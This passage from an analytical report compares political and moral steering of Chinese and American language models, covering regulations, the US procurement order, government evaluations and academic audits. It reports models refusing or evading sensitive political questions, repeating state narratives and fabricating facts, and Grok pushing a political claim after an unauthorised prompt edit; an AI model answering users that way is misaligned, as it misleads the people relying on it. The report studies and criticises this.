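The 2025 standard requires a company that installs a model on a phone or other device to include a keyword filter, keep safety logs and update the filter whenever the device is online. Someone who downloads only the weights does not get this filter. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, describes the wider effect of China's AI strategy as an export of information control.

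Inside China, the rules also affect how persistently a person can question a model. In 2024 TC260 told providers to take measures such as suspending users who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets each company set its own limit but requires it to announce that limit. Under Article 14 of the Measures, providers must also report users who use the service for illegal activities. Someone who keeps asking about a forbidden subject may therefore lose access to the model, even though patient questioning is one of the main ways to learn something useful from a partisan source.

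### What Washington requires of the models it buys

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model unless the user asks for those judgements or can easily find out about them.

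This exception lets a vendor comply with the order by being open about how it steers its model. The vendor can disclose the system prompt, the specifications for the model's behaviour or the results of its evaluations. The rule is sensible if opposed advisers are useful when their loyalties are known, because it calls for vendors to reveal a slant and doesn't depend on the assumption that a model can have none.

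The order's account of bias is less balanced. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and names no ideology from the other side of American politics. It also counts using concepts like unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI. Researchers disagree about how common these are and how to measure them, so they are partly matters of fact. A vendor that wants a federal contract might have its model understate the evidence of discrimination in lending or hiring, although that would violate the truth-seeking principle.

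*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) is the budget office's (OMB's) guidance to agencies on applying the order. Its version of the neutrality principle omits the order's words "such as DEI", so the contract rule reads as more even-handed than the order. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. New contracts must include the principles. Agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

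OMB sets no pass rate and provides no test questions. An agency must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. If the agency wants more, it can ask for the system prompt, a description of the filters, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. One method OMB mentions is to use pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for a speech praising a Republican senator and then one praising a Democrat, and check whether the model does both equally well.

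An agency can also ask whether any training took place outside the United States and whether the company changed the model to comply with another government's rules. A vendor offering Qwen or Kimi might then have to explain what the company did to satisfy Chinese regulators. These questions are optional. OMB's requirements do not apply to national security systems or to models that an agency obtains under a free open-source licence, though the agency should still check the open-source models before using them.

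If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model. In practice, the agency relies heavily on what vendors report about themselves. Writing in *Lawfare*, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate their own products and for giving existing contracts too little scrutiny.

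The order does not govern the versions of ChatGPT or Claude that private citizens use, and it states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. The order could still affect private users if a company adjusts its model for federal customers and sells the same model to everyone else. But a company could also meet the American terms by using a special system prompt for government users or by disclosing its existing prompt. The Chinese test of raw output makes it harder for a company to limit changes to one group of users.

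### American tests of Chinese models

US State and Commerce Department officials have also tested how closely Chinese models follow Beijing's positions, according to a memo Reuters reported on in July 2025. They asked models including Qwen 3 and R1 standard lists of questions in Chinese and English, and graded whether each model engaged with a question and how closely its answer matched the official Chinese line.

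The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same month, called for evaluations of Chinese models' alignment with state narratives, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), carried out this work and published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

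The rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched Beijing's narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones. The American models also did so, in 2 to 3 per cent of answers. The gap was therefore small in English but considerable in Chinese.

CAISI expanded its set of questions before testing Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, so the results are not comparable with the earlier ones. CAISI's score is the average percentage of Communist Party talking points that a model agrees with when asked about them. Kimi scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, as high as any Chinese model CAISI had tested, but only 7 per cent in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. The 2025 standard, which requires testing in every supported language, had taken effect five days before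 Moonshot released the model. Either a model can satisfy the standard in English without repeating many talking points, or the standard had not yet influenced Moonshot's training.

The score measures agreement with talking points, so it may miss other forms of steering, such as a model's refusal to discuss a protest. CAISI's published findings also did not include a matching score for US government narratives, such as justifications for past wars, so they cannot show whether American models favour their own government to a similar degree.

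CAISI also has an interest in the outcome. In the press release on DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick contrasted American AI with "adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign models "dangerous and shortsighted". His department had a policy of promoting American models while also having a duty to evaluate their rivals. This is a reason to seek confirmation from other researchers, who can run the same public weights. Naseh and colleagues' tests of R1 also support the finding that Chinese models lean towards Beijing.

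The publication record is also patchy. A former American AI diplomat writes in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release but did not publish the results for months, which the diplomat blames on indecision among Commerce Department leaders. CAISI's April 2026 assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers security and the refusal of dangerous requests. Neither gives a score for political narratives, so neither shows whether these newer models have become more or less candid about politics.

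CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry, also tests Chinese models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In July 2025 it rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu for safety and security, and placed nine at medium risk. ChinAI notes that most of CAICT's reported results do not name the model, so they are of little help to someone choosing a model for advice.

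### Steering by companies

A company can steer its model without government instruction. In February 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to make images of people after it produced pictures of German soldiers from 1943 who were Black or Asian. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The executive order describes an unnamed model that similarly changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders.

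Google's aim was understandable. A system that draws every doctor as a white man misrepresents doctors, and a wider range of faces would be more accurate. But the same adjustment made historical pictures false. Nobody in government had asked for the adjustment, and users discovered it only because the results were so conspicuous.

In May 2025 Grok, xAI's model on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI acknowledged that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company said this violated its policies, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts. An instruction to mention South Africa only when someone asked about it would have been much harder to notice, and outsiders depend on the company to disclose such instructions.

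### How different the two systems are

These forms of steering differ in how binding they are, whether the rules are public, whether users can tell when a rule has affected an answer, and what users can do about it.

| | Chinese rules for public services | American rules for federal purchases | A company's own decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules | an agency can cancel the contract and charge removal costs | no legal penalty for the choice itself |
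| Public rule | the main laws and pass rates are public, but companies need not publish their test questions | the principles are public, but vendors' disclosures to agencies may not be | the public knows what the company chooses to publish |
| Visible to users | an open refusal is visible, but an omission usually is not | only if the vendor or agency tells them | usually only when the results are odd |
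| Remedy | users can complain to the provider or regulator | agency staff can report biased answers, but the order creates no right to sue | users can complain or change to another product |

Under Article 18 of China's Interim Measures, users can complain to the authorities when a service breaks the rules. A user has clear grounds to complain about an answer that she thinks insults the nation, but not about one that leaves out a massacre, because including the massacre might itself break the rules. She could cite the accuracy requirement, but she would be asking the government to correct an omission that its own rules encourage.

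Even some of the written rules are not publicly available. In April 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the final version of a companion standard on training data, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. When CSET published its translation of the draft, it had not found a full public text of the final version.

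Some people think the two systems differ in kind because the American government is choosing what to buy, while the Chinese government is deciding what the public may read. An American company that dislikes the executive order can give up its federal customers and sell a model with any political outlook to everyone else. The First Amendment's protection of free speech would also make it very hard for Congress to impose something like Article 4 on public chatbots. A Chinese company must comply if it wants to serve the Chinese public, and the government can also act against foreign services that might fill the gap.

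The opposing view is that a reader is no better informed when a company leaves out an important argument than when a ministry does. Mill made a similar point about social stigma. The American government also exerts some pressure. As a large customer, it can influence a product without banning anything, and the order makes clear which political ideas it dislikes.

The first view is more convincing about what a society can do to correct the models that advise it. Where companies can legally publish a model that contradicts the government, someone weighing a question has some chance of finding one, and journalists can expose a company that hides how it steers its model. The Chinese rules remove much of that chance for services inside the country. But the second view is right that an American model isn't trustworthy just because no law dictated its answer. It still has to be tested to find out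 whether it has left something out.

China's rules give companies a strong reason to control their models' answers about Taiwan, protests and the Communist Party, but little reason to make those models disagree with American ones on most private moral questions. The political prohibitions protect the state, its territory and its reputation. The phrase "core socialist values" is broad, but the eight risks listed under it include no position on divorce, euthanasia or the treatment of animals. On discrimination by sex, ethnicity or belief, the Chinese standards call for much the same restraint that American companies often train into their models.

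## Where Chinese and American models agree: value surveys and similarity tests

A Chinese model could pick up Chinese attitudes to divorce or euthanasia from its training text or from the people who rated its answers, even if no rule covers these subjects. Haslett and colleagues tested this by comparing the twenty models' answers to two questionnaires with those of several thousand people in the two countries.

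### Two questionnaires and a measure of similarity

One was the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements such as "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country". People rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5. The statements cover six themes: care (not hurting others), equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The human answers came from 517 people in China and 515 in the United States. The other was the set of 19 World Values Survey items on how justifiable various actions are, which 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents had answered.

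The American models came from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the Chinese ones from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and other companies. The newest of the twenty models date from mid-2025, so the set does not include Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or GPT-6 Astra. The researchers asked each model the questions in English and in Chinese, with a system prompt that assigned it American nationality, Chinese nationality or none. The model could reply only with a number. The researchers ran every combination 20 times and averaged the replies.

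People use rating scales differently, and some give almost everything a high score. The researchers therefore standardised the answers. From each rating they subtracted the respondent's own average, and they divided the result by the respondent's standard deviation. This leaves a record of what the person rates above and below his or her usual level. After doing the same for the models, they calculated the cosine similarity between a model's standardised answers, a₁, a₂ and so on, and a person's, b₁, b₂ and so on:

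cosine similarity = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The result is 1 when the two sets of answers rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For standardised answers, it equals the ordinary correlation coefficient.

Suppose that two people and a model rate three actions from 1 to 10.

| | Divorce | Death penalty | Corporal punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
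| Anna | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Bo | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| The model | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Anna's average is 5, so her ratings become +3, 0 and −3. Bo's become 0, +3 and −3. The model's average is 6, so its ratings become +1, 0 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation would rescale each row but would not change the cosine. The similarity between the model and Anna is (3 + 0 + 3)/(√2 × √18), which is 6/6, or 1. Between the model and Bo it is 3/6, or 0.5, so the model counts as closer to Anna.

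The measure compares priorities and ignores how strict or lenient a respondent is overall. The model matches Anna perfectly even though it rates corporal punishment in the middle of the scale and she nearly rules it out. A parent who asked both whether to smack a child might get quite different advice.

### Twenty models that lean the same way

On the World Values Survey items, models' similarity to Chinese respondents was on average 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models (roughly 0.285) than for American models (roughly 0.315). On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, similarity to Chinese respondents was about 0.18 lower, and the researchers found no sign that this gap depended on where a model came from. Both gaps appeared even though the researchers compared Chinese respondents with the models' Chinese-language answers.

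The World Values Survey is the better test because it separates Chinese and American respondents more clearly. On that survey, the average Chinese answers were closer to those of individual Chinese respondents than to those of individual Americans. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans. Leaning towards Americans on that questionnaire therefore doesn't by itself show that a model answers differently from Chinese people. But all 20 models leaned towards Americans much more than the Chinese average did, so this feature of the questionnaire doesn't fully explain the result.

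The models were not especially similar to individual people in either country. In the analysis that included the prompts about nationality, the average similarity between a model and a person was about 0.43 on the World Values Survey and 0.21 on the other questionnaire, since people within each country differ widely. The method compares each model with two human populations but does not compare the models with one another, so two models can both be closer to Americans and still disagree about euthanasia.

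Refusals complicate the claim about all twenty models. Three American models (Claude Opus 4, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-V2 and Baidu's Ernie 4.5) each refused some World Values Survey items, such as the one on abortion, in all 20 attempts, so the main analysis of that survey covers only 15 models. Some of the five answered once the prompt assigned them a nationality. The analysis of those prompts left out only Yi-34B, DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-4, so the last two appear in neither analysis.

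Asking in Chinese and telling the model to answer as a Chinese person each moved its answers toward Chinese values, but only a little.

| What matched the respondent's nationality | Increase in similarity, World Values Survey | Increase in similarity, Moral Foundations Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the prompt | 0.042 | 0.017 |
| Nationality assigned to the model | 0.038 | 0.014 |
| Country of the model's maker | 0.008 | 0.004 |

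A one-line instruction about nationality thus had more effect than switching to a model from the other country. On this evidence, someone who wants a Chinese view of family duty would do better to ask an American model for one than to ask a Chinese model about family duty without mentioning nationality, though neither approach would help much.

### Which answers produce the gap

Haslett and colleagues tested which questions mattered most by removing them from the calculation one at a time, or six at a time for the moral foundations questionnaire. Removing the care statements narrowed the gap on that questionnaire by 0.056, almost a third. Americans and models both gave these statements their highest ratings, while Chinese respondents rated them about average. Removing the authority or loyalty statements widened the gap, so the models leaned less towards Americans on those themes than they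 did overall.

Four items on the World Values Survey separated the models from Chinese respondents most: homosexuality, corporal punishment, casual sex and claiming government benefits to which one is not entitled. Chinese respondents found homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than Americans did, and found corporal punishment and false benefit claims more justifiable. The models' ratings were closer to the Americans' on all four. Abortion and divorce contributed less, but in the same direction. No single item explains the result, since removing homosexuality, the most influential, closed only about a tenth of the gap. The Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did, which is the opposite of what national attitudes would predict.

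The researchers can only guess at the causes because none of the companies discloses enough about its training. They suggest the amount of English text on the internet, training on the outputs of American models, and the common practice of rewarding models for being harmless, which resembles the care theme.

This agreement doesn't show that the models are wrong. Their opposition to hitting children could be an American prejudice they have all absorbed, but the evidence on children's welfare could also support it. The survey does suggest that someone who thinks an American model is too liberal about sex, or too strict about how parents discipline their children, will rarely get a different answer by switching to a Chinese one.

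### Other comparisons of moral views

Some older evidence from dilemmas also suggests that the models agree. *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese and Western models partly by reprinting results that Jiaqing Yuan and other researchers obtained in 2024. Each dilemma set two good things against each other, such as telling the truth and protecting a friend. The models preferred truth to loyalty in 93 per cent of cases, the long term to the short term in 84 per cent, and the community to the individual in 72 per cent. Chinese and Western models had much the same order of preferences. Large models such as Alibaba's Qwen2-72B and OpenAI's GPT-4o also tended to keep to their choice when the researchers attached bad consequences to it.

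The models' preference for the community doesn't fit well with calling their shared outlook simply American, since Americans have a reputation for individualism. The four survey items on which models and Americans agreed most conspicuously concern sex, physical punishment and honesty about benefits, so the models could still hold communal values on other matters. "More like Americans" describes only where the models' answers fell on two questionnaires, not everything they value.

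An earlier study, by Xuelin Liu and other researchers in 2024, reached the opposite conclusion about origin. They compared GPT-3.5 and Gemini with two Chinese models, ChatGLM-2 and Ernie, and found individualist values in the American pair and collectivist values in the Chinese pair. Haslett and colleagues object that the study's only human answers came from 30 Chinese university students, whom Liu's team treated as a stand-in for Westerners. The result may have been right about those four models, but they are several generations old, so it is weak evidence about their successors.

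More recent evidence of a national difference comes from Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*. They took statements from Kialo, a debate website covering questions such as whether organ donation should be mandatory, and asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 to argue both sides of each before agreeing or disagreeing. Each answer counted towards one or more of the six dimensions that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede used to describe national cultures. Agreeing that governments should push for entirely renewable energy, for example, scored +2 for long-term orientation, and disagreeing scored −2.

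The Chinese and American models disagreed on several statements in ways that matched Hofstede's description of the two countries. The American models agreed that unpaid internships should be banned and that everyone should have the right and means to decide when and how to die, and the Chinese models disagreed with both. The researchers conclude that models reflect the values of the country that produced them. However, they used only statements that the two groups had answered differently, so this comparison can show the direction of the disagreements but not how common they were.

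When the researchers scored each model on all the relevant statements, the models did not group by country. The following scores come from English prompts for the American models and Chinese prompts for the Chinese ones.

| A higher score means | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more acceptance of unequal power | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| more individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
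| more emphasis on achievement and distinct gender roles | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| more avoidance of uncertainty | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| more long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| more approval of enjoyment over restraint | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

DeepSeek is closer to Llama than to Qwen on every dimension except individualism, where the two Chinese models have the same score. GPT-4.1 is closer to Qwen than to Llama on four of the six dimensions. Negru and colleagues suggest that Qwen and DeepSeek may express different but equally genuine sides of Chinese culture, one Confucian and the other socialist, or that DeepSeek may have been built with foreign users in mind. With only two models from each country and such large differences within each pair, it is hard to attribute anything to nationality, and someone choosing a second model to consult would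 learn more from the models' individual scores than from their country of origin.

The study has other weaknesses. The four models that answered the statements had also scored what agreement with each one meant. Four people checked a sample of 56 statements and confirmed about 95 per cent of the relevance judgements, but the Chinese versions came from Google Translate and no Chinese speaker reviewed them. Still, a deliberator could use the disagreement about assisted dying, since each model had to write out arguments before it answered. Averages over a whole questionnaire can hide such disagreements, and the two sides could easily agree on most moral questions but disagree on a few that matter.

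Questions about officials and institutions seem to be among those few. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, asked six models in nine languages to rate how acceptable various actions were. DeepSeek was the only Chinese model. Some questions concerned bribery, whistleblowing, tax evasion, nepotism or civil disobedience, and others concerned private matters such as deceiving a friend. In Mandarin, DeepSeek was stricter than Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok about the institutional cases but did not clearly differ from them about the private ones. In English, it differed from them at most slightly about the institutional cases.

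The difference in Mandarin was modest. In random pairs of one DeepSeek rating and one Western model's rating, the Western rating would be higher about 16 percentage points more often than it would be lower. Powdthavee attributes the difference to political moderation, citing Pan and Xu's work on censorship. This fits the pattern, because a rule against undermining the state would affect advice on civil disobedience but not advice on lying to a friend. But the ratings do not show whether training made DeepSeek disapprove of law-breaking or cautious about the subject. If the cause is caution, a reader in China who asks whether to expose a corrupt employer gets a sterner answer for reasons unrelated to the merits of her case.

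The same study also found signs of convergence in the wider set of languages. Denmark and China differ greatly on international indices of corruption, the rule of law and press freedom, yet the models gave nearly the same answers in Danish and Chinese to the less explicit versions of the institutional cases. Powdthavee suggests that training has pulled the answers in Chinese towards a Western norm. He noticed this only after looking at the data, so it is a hypothesis for later work to test.

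### Whether models also write the same things

Questionnaires restrict a model to a few possible replies, which could make different models look alike. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked instead at free writing. From records of real conversations with chatbots they collected about 26,000 requests that have no single right answer, and they used 100 of these for their main tests. Each of 25 models answered every request 50 times. A separate program then converted each reply into an embedding, a long list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings, and the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the lists. (These figures are not comparable with those from the surveys, where the numbers are moral ratings.)

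The models gave similar replies when they received the same request 50 times, with an average similarity above 0.8 for 79 per cent of the combinations of model and request. Replies from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, and most of the models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

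Among the reported pairs, DeepSeek-V3 had a similarity of 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the developer's country made almost no difference in this comparison. Two pairs are too few to show whether country matters more generally, and more than half of the requests in the full collection called for creative writing, where developers have no political reason to differ.

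A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the scores are less striking than they look. A score of 0.8 seems high compared with about 0.11 for replies to unrelated requests, but any two sensible answers to one request share a topic, vocabulary and format, whatever their ideas. From replies that Jiang and colleagues had supplied, the critics picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8.

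The least similar models in the original study scored 0.71, about as close as two different ideas usually are when they answer the same request. Even with a score of 0.81, a Chinese model and an American one, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, could still disagree a good deal. For example, two letters to a nurse who has seen a colleague steal drugs would share most of their subject and much of their wording, even if one advised her to report the theft and the other advised her to keep quiet. An embedding could place the letters close together even though they differ on what she needs to know.

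The critics did not conclude that the models are diverse. When they asked 15 American models for metaphors about time, a river appeared in 80 per cent of the replies, compared with 90 per cent in the original researchers' data. Pairs of replies from the original study also scored above 0.8 for similarity two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. But people have compared time to a river in writing since Heraclitus, so it is impossible to tell whether models are unusually repetitive without knowing what people would write. The critics tried to collect human answers from paid online participants but excluded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

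They also found that telling a model to write as a poet known for startling images made its metaphors more varied by several measures and reduced the share of replies that used the most common idea, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. A user might therefore get part of the benefit of consulting a second model by asking the first one for an answer that most models would not give.

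*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with human ones. The researchers chose 390 questions in 13 languages from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Volunteers had already written answers to these questions, at least three for most of them. The researchers asked each question 50 times to each of 23 open-weight models from five families: Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3, Mistral's models, OLMo 2 and Aya Expanse.

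| Two answers to the same question from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| the same model | 0.857 |
| two different models | 0.750 |
| two different people | 0.657 |

On this scale, asking a different model instead of asking the same one again gains a little over half as much as asking a second person would.

Davey and colleagues don't separate Chinese from Western models in their main results, but their figures provide some evidence on the point. Every pairing of two model families had an average similarity of at least 0.717, well above the human figure. This includes the pairings of Qwen with each of four non-Chinese families, one of them Mistral's.

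Some of the gap between models and people may come from writing style. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. Cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the result for repeated answers from one model, but the researchers did not report the same check for pairs of different models. They also used only one embedding program to compare different models. The human score of 0.657 is lower than the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for models expressing different ideas. This could mean that models share a polite, orderly way of writing that raises their scores even when the content differs, but the comparison is uncertain because the two studies used different questions.

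The study also suggests that the problem could grow as models improve. Models that were better at translating into a language, which the researchers took as a sign of competence in it, wrote answers in that language that were less varied relative to people's. Competence may not be the cause, since the training that improves a model may separately narrow the range of its answers. If the pattern holds for the strongest models, which this study did not include, a person who consults the best model from each country may find less variety than someone who consults two mediocre ones.

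None of these scores measures how often two models make the same mistake, which determines how independent their advice is. Two models can describe a drug in nearly identical words but give different doses. Requests for metaphors and mottos have no wrong answers, so they can't show whether models make the same mistakes.

### What a forced number leaves out

In the survey by Haslett and colleagues, models replied only with a number, so two models that gave the same rating could still be real alternatives. For example, if two advisers both rate euthanasia at 6, one may be thinking of relief from pain and the other of a patient's right to decide. A family at a hospital bedside would want to hear about both, and about the risk that relatives put pressure on the patient.

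Averaging also hides how much a model's replies vary. A model that rates an action at 1 in half its replies and at 10 in the other half has an average of 5.5, the same as a model that switches between 5 and 6. Someone who asks only once would get an extreme rating from the first model, which is erratic, and a middling one from the second, which is undecided. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire also asks how well a statement describes "you", and it is unclear what a model's answer refers to, since a model has no upbringing, country or children.

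The wording of the items may also make the models look more alike than they are. When Powdthavee's questions stated outright that an institution had failed, answers varied no more between languages than they did for the private dilemmas. When the questions left this uncertain, answers varied significantly more than for the private dilemmas. Powdthavee thinks that explicit words such as "bribe" trigger a uniform response learned in post-training, and that vaguer descriptions let other influences affect the answer. His direct comparison of explicit and vague questions was not statistically significant, so this explanation is uncertain. But the World Values Survey items are very explicit. They name abortion, suicide or the death penalty without giving circumstances, whereas people who seek advice usually describe a situation and may not know which moral label it deserves.

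The questionnaires are also a poor guide to the subjects for which a long reflection would matter most. None of the 19 World Values Survey actions concerns people who will live centuries from now or the treatment of artificial minds, if there could be any. The preference for the long term in the ethical dilemmas is more relevant, but favouring the long term in a choice between two good things is different from having a view on how much the present generation should sacrifice for the year 3000. Neither China nor America has a settled public opinion on such questions for a model to resemble, and little has been written about them. Models might agree on them because they learned from the same few philosophers, or they might differ more than they do about divorce, and agreement on the survey items is not evidence for either possibility.

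A test of advice on these subjects would have to examine the arguments the models give. Researchers could ask models from both countries what people today owe to distant generations, remove the models' names from the answers, and have readers list every distinct consideration in each one. If the Chinese models raised considerations that careful readers found important and that the American models did not raise even when asked repeatedly, the Chinese models would be adding something, even if every model reached the same verdict.

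## Audits of answers about Chinese politics

Unlike the value surveys, audits of answers about protests, dissidents and disputed territory have found large differences between Chinese and American models. In 2023, the main difference was that Chinese models refused to answer. As of late 2026, most of the leading Chinese models answer, and they often take the Chinese government's side.

### How often the early models refused

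Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions in June 2023, each asking about a person, event, law or organisation. To find subjects that the Chinese government had tried to suppress, they used events censored on social media and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They took the remaining subjects from Human Rights Watch's reports on China. They tested seven models from 2023 and two from 2025, asking each model every question in 100 separate conversations (fewer for Baidu's Ernie Bot). These are the approximate results for questions in Chinese.

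| Model | Maker's country | Refusals | Wholly inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | China | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | China | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | China | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | China | 10% | 9% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | United States | 2% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | United States | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-4o (2025) | United States | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 2, two versions (2023) | United States | 1 to 3% | not measured |

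CEIAS summarises these results as a refusal rate of 30 to 60 per cent for Chinese models. That range excludes ChatGLM, whose refusal rate of 10 per cent was much closer to those of the American models than to BaiChuan's.

The accuracy results are also less one-sided than the refusals. Pan and Xu called an answer wholly inaccurate if it left out the central facts. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. DeepSeek and Ernie Bot failed this test much more often than the American models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM did slightly better than GPT-4.

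The wholly inaccurate answers followed three patterns. Some disputed the premise of the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China described him as one, and added that everyone should obey the law. Other answers avoided the point, such as one about internet censorship that left out the Great Firewall. The rest contained fabrications, such as the claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist.

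BaiChuan most often refused to answer questions about democratic movements such as the Tiananmen protests, followed by ethnic issues and then local protests. According to Pan and Xu, the other Chinese models showed a similar pattern of refusals. They seldom refused to discuss China's leaders and policies.

The study's measures detect refusals better than they detect endorsements of the government. Pan and Xu counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot" and was at most 100 characters long. A longer reply that reported Gao Yu's arrest and then defended it would not count as a refusal. It would not count as wholly inaccurate either if it included the main facts.

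### Explanations other than censorship

Chinese models might refuse to answer for reasons unrelated to the government's rules. They may have learned from Chinese text that barely mentions certain subjects. Their makers may have had less money and skill, or Chinese customers may want different things from a chatbot. Pan and Xu tested these explanations in two ways.

They also asked the same questions in English. If Chinese text were the main cause of refusals, a Chinese model should refuse far less in English, and an American model should refuse often in Chinese. Models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. GPT-4o, an American model, answered almost every question in Chinese.

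The translations make this test less exact than it seems. In Pan and Xu's full published list of questions, the English version asks about the "Great Chinese Famine", while the Chinese version uses the official expression, "three years of difficulty". Similarly, the English refers to the Tiananmen "protests and massacre" and the Chinese to the "June Fourth incident". The blunter English may have caused some refusals that a literal translation would have avoided. If so, the language of the question has a larger effect than the study suggests.

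Pan and Xu also used their judgement to choose 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, then checked that information was available on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. If weak technology or unusual customers explained the Chinese models' refusals, the models should have refused these questions too, but they did so far less often. Their answers were about as long as those of the American models, except for GPT-4o, which wrote much more than any other model.

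The less sensitive subjects also tend to be better known. Any model's training data will include more about Mao than about Qian Yunhui, a village leader whose death in Zhejiang is the subject of one of the sensitive questions. This might explain some of the invented answers, but it cannot explain the refusals, since the American models hardly ever refused either kind of question.

Pan and Xu warn that their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals, because they could not observe the same company with and without the rules. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused less than later Chinese models. This fits the idea that the rules mattered, but it is only one model, and its academic origins may also explain why it refused less.

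### From refusal to endorsement

Within six months, DeepSeek's models came to give far fewer complete answers to sensitive questions in Chinese. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* draws on tests in which the non-profit SpeechMap put the same 50 questions to successive versions. V3, from December 2024, gave complete answers to 52 per cent of the questions in Chinese. The first R1, from January 2025, did so for 30 per cent, and the May update for only one question, or 2 per cent.

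The updated model gave evasive replies to most of the other questions rather than openly refusing them. Many of these replies were templates that repeated official positions, such as that Tibet is an inalienable part of China. The first R1 sometimes used such templates too, but it more often gave detailed answers that withheld certain facts or dismissed them as biased. China Media Project suggests that DeepSeek's success brought it closer government attention. Its chief executive met China's premier in January 2025 and attended a meeting chaired by Xi Jinping in February, and dozens of local governments adopted its models. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but it does not show that anyone ordered the change.

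ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, published in 2024 before DeepSeek became famous, found that DeepSeek followed the Party's positions more faithfully than three other Chinese models. This was true both on DeepSeek's own website and on Hugging Face, a site where people share and run open-weight models.

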